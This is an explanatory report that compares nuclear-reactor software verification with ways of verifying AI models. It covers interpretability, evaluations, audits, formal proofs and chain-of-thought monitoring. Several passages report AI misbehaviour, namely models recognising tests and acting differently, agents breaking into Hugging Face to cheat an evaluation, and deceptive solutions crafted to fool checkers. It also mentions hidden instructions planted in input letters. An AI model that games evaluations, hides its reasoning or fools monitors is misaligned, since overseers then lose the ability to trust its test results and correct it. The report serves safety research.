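The radiographer's sampling has the same weakness as the audit of Darlington's redesigned software. It would probably miss a single faulty weld in the cleared films, but it could show that the model has begun to miss many defects.

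The other use was handling radioactive waste at Sellafield and at older sites. One model would identify particular items visually, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The model currently detects about 80 percent of the items, whereas the manual process has sent nothing to the wrong waste stream. The detector can correct the model when the model picks the wrong item, but if the detector checks only the items picked, it will not find those the model missed. The safety case would need another check on the remaining waste.

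ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said this was not a formal regulatory position and that any approval would depend on the detailed design. It suggests starting with strict controls and gradually relaxing them as operators learn how often the AI is wrong, which Darlington's freeze did not allow. Relaxing controls gradually works best where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A protection system acts too rarely for operators to learn how often it is wrong this way.

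These modest uses could still save a lot of money. ONR roughly estimates that weld inspection could save £20 million per new power station. It also cites the waste industry's own estimates of £100 million to £500 million in savings from a model that measures how runny sludge is, and more than £400 million from automated sorting. Owners can therefore gain much of AI's commercial value without connecting it to a reactor's protection system.

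### What the American regulator accepts

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI. In November 2026, an NRC web page still gave that conclusion. It implies that the NRC sees little need for new rules, but it does not establish that an AI protection system could satisfy the existing ones. The page names no AI system that the NRC has approved for a reactor safety function.

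AI is nevertheless spreading quickly through American plants. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that AI was offered for operations at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors in 2026 and accepted at most of them. One product, a virtual assistant called NIVA, launched in August.

A future applicant proposing to use AI could try Constellation's argument at Limerick, that the plant would survive a complete failure of the computer. The applicant would also have to show that the plant could cope with any harmful action by the AI, such as starting or stopping equipment at the wrong moment. The software would still have to meet the NRC's quality requirements for safety software, which assume that reviewers can trace the design.

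### Does keeping AI to advice cost safety?

An unreliable model could still make a reactor safer if it added to the existing protection instead of replacing it. Suppose the conventional system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers also let a model trip the reactor. If the model works only half the time, and fails independently of the conventional system, it halves the number of unprotected accidents. Seven successes in seven tests would show, with 99 percent confidence, that the model works at least half the time. A rule that limited AI to giving advice would prevent this benefit.

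As with any backup, the benefit shrinks if the two systems can fail for the same reasons. The model would also cause some false trips, and the cooling systems have to work after every shutdown, so a model that tripped the reactor unnecessarily once a year might do more harm than good.

The three regulators reply that they have not confined AI to advice. They give the example of AI replacing people who handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box, and accept that the risk of the AI damaging the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid. Adelard notes that British safety law allows an owner to offset the risks AI adds against those it removes, provided the remaining risk is tolerable. In 2024 ONR warned that preconceptions about what a regulator will accept can lead to "overly conservative thinking", so some of the restriction comes from the industry's expectations.

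The case for wider use of AI is strongest where it takes people out of danger or adds a new check. Reactor protection has the weakest case, because the conventional system already works well and nobody can measure how much a model would improve it.

### Guerra and Khlaaf: is AI weakening nuclear safety standards?

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, worry less about AI running reactors than about how AI companies' demand for electricity is affecting nuclear regulation. The companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are responding by weakening the rules and the regulators' independence.

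Their main evidence is a US executive order of May 2025. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor, less than half the time the NRC took to approve Limerick's new controls. The order also calls for reconsidering two foundations of radiation protection: the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no completely safe level, and the principle that owners should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

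If regulators accept a larger risk from radiation, they may also accept more frequent accidents, and protection systems will then need less evidence of reliability. For example, allowing ten times as many unprotected accidents would cut the tests required of a shutdown computer from 46,000 to 4,600, which would make the computer much easier to approve without making it any safer.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to draft licensing documents. Some of their evidence is out of date because models have improved greatly. This includes a factual quiz on which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50 percent, and a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Their better argument is that writing a safety case forces the owner to understand the plant's risks. An owner who only reviews a model's draft may understand them less well, even if the draft is correct.

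They also predicted that checking AI drafts would probably take longer than writing the documents without AI. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that, according to the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, AI was shortening the agency's own reviews. Faster reviewers may miss more mistakes, however. The NRC could test this by planting known errors in sample applications and comparing how many its staff find with and without AI.

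The NRC defends its wider changes as a way to avoid repeating work. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use results from demonstration projects run by the Departments of Energy and War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC says it will still evaluate safety independently. This answers part of the criticism, because reusing sound test data does not lower a standard, but the objection to the 18-month limit remains, since it could leave reviewers too little time to question the data.

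Britain's regulators face a milder version of the same pressure. The sandbox's money came from a government fund meant to encourage AI, and one of its stated aims was to speed up AI's use in nuclear plants. ONR says a separate team will make any licensing decision. It is considering asking the industry to pay for future sandboxes, which would make that separation more important.

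## Find out what can be verified in a general-purpose AI model

Each model in the British nuclear sandbox did one job, such as finding defects in welds. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6, answers almost any request in text, writes programs and operates other software. Each nuclear verification method has a counterpart for such a model, but most of the conditions that made the nuclear methods work are missing.

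### Five properties that made trip computers checkable

| Property | Trip computer | General-purpose model | Does a narrower use restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short specification | Tables give the required output for every combination of conditions | Nobody can list the right answer to every request | Largely, if the model may give only a few answers |
| Known safe state | Shutting the reactor down | Refusing can do harm, and so can stopping halfway through a task | Yes, if a person or an older system can take over |
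| Fixed program | The operator changes it only after a review | Developers release new versions often | Yes, if the developer freezes the model and the software around it |
| Bounded operational profile | A fixed set of sensors, each with a known range | Any text, including text from attackers | Partly |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | The program has no way to tell a realistic test from a real demand | The model may recognise a test | Partly, if testers reuse real inputs |

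Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model only to read referral letters and pick one of six clinics. The specification is short because a doctor can supply the right answer for each letter. If the model's answer is not one of the six, software defaults to a safe state by passing the letter to a clerk. The hospital can keep one version of the model for a year and use last year's letters as the operational profile. It can also test the model by mixing old letters in with each day's new ones, since the two would be hard for the model to tell apart.

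Two weaknesses remain. First, a letter can contain anything, including hidden instructions to the model, although even a successful attack could only send a patient to the wrong clinic. Second, the model keeps all its other abilities. A trip computer with fewer functions has less code, but this model is restricted only by the software around it. Approval for sorting letters would therefore not show that the same model is safe with access to patients' records.

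The fixed program is the easiest property to restore, but an outsider also needs to know that the provider is running the approved version. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then attach a cryptographic proof that this model produced a given response, though not that the response was safe. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is too much for every response. If a regulator could demand proofs afterwards for a random one in a thousand responses, the extra computing would be only 7 to 10 percent.

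### Inspecting neurons instead of code

At Darlington, analysts compared tables of what the program should do with tables of what it did. Interpretability research tries to produce the equivalent of the second set of tables for a neural network. Many of the network's weights, the numbers set in training, belong to units called neurons. When a neuron in a language model is active, it adds a fixed pattern to the running state that the model uses to choose its next word.

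Researchers long considered individual neurons unreadable because many respond to unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron reacted to cats' faces and to car bonnets and grilles. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts, and studied that network instead. This is unsatisfactory for an inspector because the second network only approximates the first.

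In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. A preliminary audit of an open model, Qwen3-32B, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. An estimated 90 percent of these halves have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how the auditor treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

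Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, 2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions, about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

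Goodfire's more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers a single model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given only that description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a real achievement, but the descriptions are far less exact than a function table. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5 percent of the time in either direction. Of 100,000 passages, 95 would be correctly identified as activating the neuron and about 5,000 would be wrongly identified as doing so.

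Size is another difficulty. In a network with a million neurons, 2 to 4 percent of the neuron halves is 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained parts, and one overlooked case was enough to disable Turkey Point's sequencers. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of the activations they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that an inspector could concentrate on the rest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so an inspector still has more to read in a larger model.

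Even a perfect description of every neuron would not include the requirements, which are the other half of the Darlington comparison. An inspector could learn that a neuron promotes the word "John" without learning whether the model will give a patient dangerous advice.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes.

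Partial inspection of a model is already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. They also tested methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. A regulator who relied on quiz scores might have accepted that the knowledge was gone.

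Inspectors can now describe what most neurons in some open models do, and can sometimes trace a suspicious behaviour to its cause. But a regulator would also want them to rule out dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers test models with two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer. A behaviour evaluation measures what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives a user when honesty would lower its score. Success in a capability evaluation proves that the ability exists, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or more attempts might have succeeded.

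The engineers at Hinkley Point C expected 50,000 tests to take 174 days. An AI developer can run 50,000 short conversations in far less time by using many copies of a model. Judging the answers is harder than running the tests. Developers often use another AI model as the judge, and if the two models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, as an oracle and a program can when both come from the same misreading.

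The target may also need to be stricter for an AI model. One failure in 10,000 demands is a high standard for a shutdown system that acts about once a year, but a model that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day at that rate. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of each failure. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers search for the rare prompts that work and then use them repeatedly.

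Random testing is slow to find very rare failures, so researchers are adapting methods from reliability engineering to speed it up. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to set rigorous limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, the closest AI equivalent to a probability of failure on demand. One established technique, importance sampling, makes failures more likely during testing and then adjusts the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 200,000 attempts, and importance sampling makes such answers a thousand times more likely. In 10,000 attempts, testers would expect about 50 harmful answers, where ordinary random testing would very likely find none. The resulting estimate would still apply only to the prompts the testers chose.

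All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides evidence that it may not. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of the model's internal state in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the snapshot. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where Claude internally treated a situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in writing. The training does not force the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

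A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does both, passing tests becomes much weaker evidence that the model is reliable. Suppose a model fails on one real request in 1,000, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It would have a 63 percent chance of passing 4,600 tests in a row, compared with 1 percent for a model that failed as often in tests as in real use. Testers could make up for this by running ten times as many tests, but only if they knew the nine-in-ten figure. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would help.

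Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire has built detectors for an internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating. Such detectors matter more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

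Testers today can justify only a failure rate for one version of a model on requests like those they tried, assuming the model did not behave differently because it was being tested. Regulators need a rate that holds in actual use, including under attack.

### What outside auditors can see

The AI counterpart of Sizewell B's evidence of good production is a company's safety framework, which sets out the tests, safeguards and goals the company commits to.

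Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the outcome of one such goal. In February 2026 the company committed to building an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties run against its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October. A published goal with a deadline and a stated comparison is better evidence than a general promise, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. At Sizewell B, three of the five independent checks went to companies that were neither the supplier nor the station's owner.

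An outside auditor's findings depend on the access the developer allows. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues distinguished several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to the model and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. They also argue for access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

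Much of the recent evidence would be unavailable to a black-box auditor. Researchers needed access to Claude's internal activity to find that it had treated a situation as a test without writing so. The neuron studies by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap used models whose weights anyone can download, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to closed models with unpublished designs. However, auditors may not need every kind of access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their method could sometimes work out how a deliberately misaligned model had gone wrong without seeing its training data.

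Evaluators still have to negotiate for access. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers efforts to place evaluators inside AI companies, and questions from METR, an independent evaluation group, about the methods behind risk reports. A nuclear inspector does not have to negotiate, because the operator cannot run the reactor without a licence.

For now, an audit can support the claim that a company kept its promises, but only as far as the company let others look. An audit would be more useful if it could show that people with no stake in the outcome chose what to examine, saw whatever they asked for, and could have stopped the release.

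### Proofs about small networks

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the usual method, which calculates the range of possible outputs from the range of possible inputs, layer by layer.

In their example, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One unit adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The next unit adds the two results. A verifier that treats these results as unrelated calculates a range from −4 to 4 for their sum. But the second input cancels out, leaving twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2. If the safety limit is 3, a verifier must track this cancellation to prove that the network stays within the limit.

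When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, a verifier can divide the inputs into smaller regions and check each one. In many networks, each neuron either passes its signal on or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. A good verifier rules out nearly all of them at once, but in the worst case the work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

An annual contest shows how far this has come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks and the properties that the competing tools tried to prove:

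| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not change the label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to every pixel does not change the label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turning advice obeys set rules over ranges of five readings |
| Text filters | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its classification |
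| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | The machine stays within its safety limits from every state certified as safe |

The 138-million-parameter classifier was the largest network entered, but the tools could not necessarily prove every property of it. The transformers are more relevant because language models are also transformers. They had two or three layers, were simplified to make verification easier, and classified only about 60 percent of images correctly. Cammarata refers to language models with trillions of parameters, more than ten million times as many as these transformers had.

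Larger computers help somewhat. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors. One technique cut peak memory use by about half, but for deeper networks it made the ranges too wide to be useful. A second technique kept the ranges exact but cut peak memory use by only 34 to 39 percent.

The proofs also depend on the tools working correctly. The winning tool gave one wrong or unsupported answer in the contest's main track, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Darlington's analysts repeated their automated proofs by hand because they feared this kind of error. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

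The text filters are the closest to a safety use for language models. One screens medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the small filter classifies them. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and used the tools to try to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so it does not apply to an unusual rewording that the model places outside the box.

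Even listing the possible inputs to a whole language model is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ texts just ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a verifier that can only query the model cannot feasibly prove a property of every text up to even a modest length. It recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a formal structure, which would again restore verifiability by narrowing the model's use.

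A verifier can prove that a small network gives the same label to every input in a precisely defined region. A regulator worried about weapons would like proof that a large model never helps anyone build one, but that proof would require a mathematical definition of "helps", which nobody has.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach called "guaranteed safe AI" that avoids proving anything about the large model itself. It has three parts: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In one version, the AI proposes each action and a checker allows it only with such a proof.

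Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a water tank, and the specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. In the world model, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute when the outlet is closed. If the AI proposes to close the outlet for ten minutes when the level is 8.5 metres, the level could reach 10.5 metres, so the checker blocks the action and the outlet stays open. If the AI proposes five minutes, the level can reach at most 9.5 metres, so the checker allows it. Safety no longer depends on understanding the AI, so its developer can make it as large and hard to interpret as they like.

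The obvious objection is that nobody can prove the world model is true. If a storm raises the level by 0.4 metres a minute, the level reaches 10.5 metres after five minutes and the tank overflows, even though every step of the proof was valid. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that a proof is about symbols, and that for most serious dangers from AI nobody has a model or measurements detailed enough to connect the symbols to the world.

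One set of problems in the verification contest is a small example of the gap. Tools had to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the "drone" was itself a neural network trained to approximate a drone's motion. A successful proof would apply to a real drone only to the extent that the network matched the drone's motion.

Supporters reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can be deliberately pessimistic, and people can read it, criticise it and test it by experiment. A monitor can also watch for conditions outside the model. In the storm, it would detect after one minute that the level had risen to 8.9 metres, above the model's limit of 8.7, and open the outlet with more than a metre to spare.

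This is a good answer for the tank, and nuclear engineers already work this way. Darlington's proofs also took the accident analysis as given, and plant designers use pessimistic assumptions because they cannot model a pipe break exactly. It works because a tank has few quantities to measure, changes slowly and has a safe state. A general-purpose model that gives advice has none of these advantages. Its world model would have to predict what millions of people do with the advice, and a monitor might detect the harm only after it had happened.

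With today's methods, the approach can support a claim that an AI will keep a simple, well-understood machine within stated limits, as long as the machine behaves as modelled. A regulator would want the same kind of guarantee about a general-purpose model's effects on people, but nobody has a world model that could support one.

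## Measure the capability lost by making AI easier to verify

Removing the self-checking code at Darlington reduced capability, but nobody estimated by how much. AI researchers can often measure such a loss by training two versions of a model, one designed to be easier to check and one without that constraint, and giving both the same test.

### State the price in accuracy or in computing

Suppose an unrestricted model solves 80 percent of a set of problems, and a more checkable model trained with the same amount of computing solves 60 percent. The checkable model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. If it also reaches 80 percent once its developer spends ten times as much on computing, the loss can instead be measured as that extra spending. A developer with a fixed budget needs the accuracy figure, while a regulator who wants to know whether a checkable model could do the job at all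 needs the computing figure.

Researchers usually try several degrees of restriction and plot performance against some measure of verifiability. The best designs form a line called a frontier, along which improving one means giving up some of the other. A better method shifts the whole frontier, allowing higher performance at the same level of verifiability.

The comparison has to use the best unrestricted model available, since a weaker one would understate the capability lost. The measure of verifiability matters just as much. If researchers reward short explanations, for instance, a short but misleading explanation will score well, and the model will seem easier to verify with no loss of capability.

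### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that making AI easier to verify often sacrifices no capability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objected to pairing an unreadable model with a separate explanation and preferred models that people can read directly. Such an explanation must be wrong in places, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary.

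Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin compared it with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On records from one Florida county, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Her general explanation is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

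A readable model can also reveal mistakes in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. Doctors could see this dangerous rule and remove it. The readable model also predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

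The court example is weaker than it looks. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right only about 65 percent of the time. When the records contain little information about the outcome, simple and complicated models will be about equally accurate because neither can predict it well.

Rudin's claim is most convincing where each input already means something, as a patient's age or blood pressure does. A reactor's pressures and flows are like this too, so engineers can write trip rules as a table. A single pixel or letter means very little, so a model that handles images or text has to build its own concepts. Even then, making the model readable can reduce its accuracy only slightly. Rudin and her colleagues built a classifier that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. *This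 Looks Like That* (2019) reports that it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy against comparable unreadable networks. The measured loss is far larger for language models.

### Remove most of a network's connections

In an ordinary language model, each neuron has so many connections that nobody can trace what it contributes to an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most of the weights were zero. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

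The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest still performed to a fixed standard. They call what remains a circuit, and they used its size to measure how readable the model was. The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

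The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. The researchers also traced a circuit for closing nested lists. It estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. An inspector would value this result because reading the circuit revealed a failure before anyone had tested for it.

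The readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of equal capability. At that rate, if an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, its readable equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow this gap but doubt that such networks will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and more readable, so the trade-off can be improved, but so far this has been shown only in very small models.

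A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the method could take less compute if researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translated between them only for a narrow topic such as deception. Their results with this approach are preliminary.

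### A small circuit can be the wrong one

A researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme repeated the experiment and reported the results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models did usually have smaller circuits, but some circuits misrepresented what the model was doing.

In one check, the researcher tested the removal procedure on a nonsense rule the model had never learned, in which the right answer was "is" after a phrase containing a man's name and "when" after one containing a woman's name. The procedure still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time. This circuit had about 30 neurons and other small parts, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". By removing the right parts, the procedure had in effect built a new program from the model.

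Another check used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. In every sentence used to find the circuits, the two people were a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of the same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been using that shortcut.

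The researcher had also chosen a way of switching off unwanted parts because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that the alternative, which gave circuits of about 100 parts, was more accurate. If so, choosing by size favoured the worse explanation. These results are evidence against the removal procedure rather than sparse training itself, but they make the 16-fold figure a doubtful measure of verifiability. A better measure would also depend on whether the circuit predicts the full model's mistakes on new inputs, as the circuit for nested lists did.

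### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

An overseer may not need to understand a model if the model's answers are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to reach correct answers, its written solutions became hard to follow. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

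The researchers then trained the model against a checker whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing. Sometimes they rewarded the model for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. They added the deceptive solutions to the checker's next round of training, which made the checker harder to fool. People also became better at judging the model's honest solutions, although they had taken no part in the training.

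The model trained to give answers that are easier to verify gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60 percent for the first model and 80 percent for the second. The lost accuracy is called the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work. One model learns to solve the problem, and a second rewrites the solution in a form that a checker can follow, without changing the answer. They used smaller models than OpenAI had:

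| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 percent |
| Trained only for correctness | 57.0 percent |
| Trained for correctness and checkability together | 22.3 percent |
| Trained for correctness, with a separate translator | 56.9 percent |

The capability loss almost disappears, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translated solutions, so we don't know how much easier the solutions became for people to verify. They also acknowledge that the combined model may have done badly because it could not work through a problem before writing its proof.

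A translated solution also may not describe how the first model found its answer. This is harmless in mathematics, where an argument only has to be valid. It would matter if an overseer wanted to know why a model had recommended one supplier over another, because a good argument for the choice could hide the real reason.

### Prove that small changes do not matter

Of these trades between capability and verifiability, certified robustness is the best measured, because a proof either succeeds or fails. For each test image, a verifier tries to prove that no change within a set limit would alter the classifier's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which the proof succeeds, and standard accuracy as the share of unaltered images the classifier gets right.

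De Palma and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, report results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of them correctly. Networks trained for certification did much worse:

| Allowed change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
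|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 80 percent | About 63 percent |
| 8 | About 53 percent | About 35 percent |

Part of this loss comes from robustness itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, each of which an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose one strong clue is right 95 percent of the time, and 400 weak clues each favour the right answer by only 0.15, with random noise of size 1. Averaging the weak clues cuts the noise to 0.05, so a classifier that uses them is right 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.3 towards the wrong answer makes it wrong 99.9 percent of the time. If the strong clue is too large to reverse, a robust classifier has to rely on it and is right only 95 percent of the time.

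The rest of the loss comes from the need for proof. The classifier's answer on an image may be safe from attack even when the verifier cannot prove it, so researchers also attack the classifier and count how many answers stay correct. The true robustness lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. A regulator who insists on proof therefore rejects some good classifiers only because nobody can prove they are good.

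Recent methods have reduced the loss of accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improved standard accuracy at the larger limit on CIFAR-10 and left robustness roughly unchanged. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports more certified accuracy than earlier methods with no loss of standard accuracy. These gains are relative to other certified classifiers, in which most of the loss had already occurred. Proofs against larger changes remain scarce. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) doubled the random noise that its method uses, which raised certified accuracy against fairly large changes from 5.4 to 24.8 percent on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, but still left three-quarters of the images without a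 certificate.

### Why written reasoning helps overseers

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each word. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models get round this limit by writing down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back in. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, which a person or another model can check for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has caught misaligned behaviour in training this way.

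Researchers from several leading laboratories called the opportunity to monitor a model's chain of thought "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) and accepted that some misbehaviour would still escape notice. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that gets 90 percent right on both counts scores 0.81. Even the second monitor may be hard to use, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, more than 99 percent of its alarms will be false.

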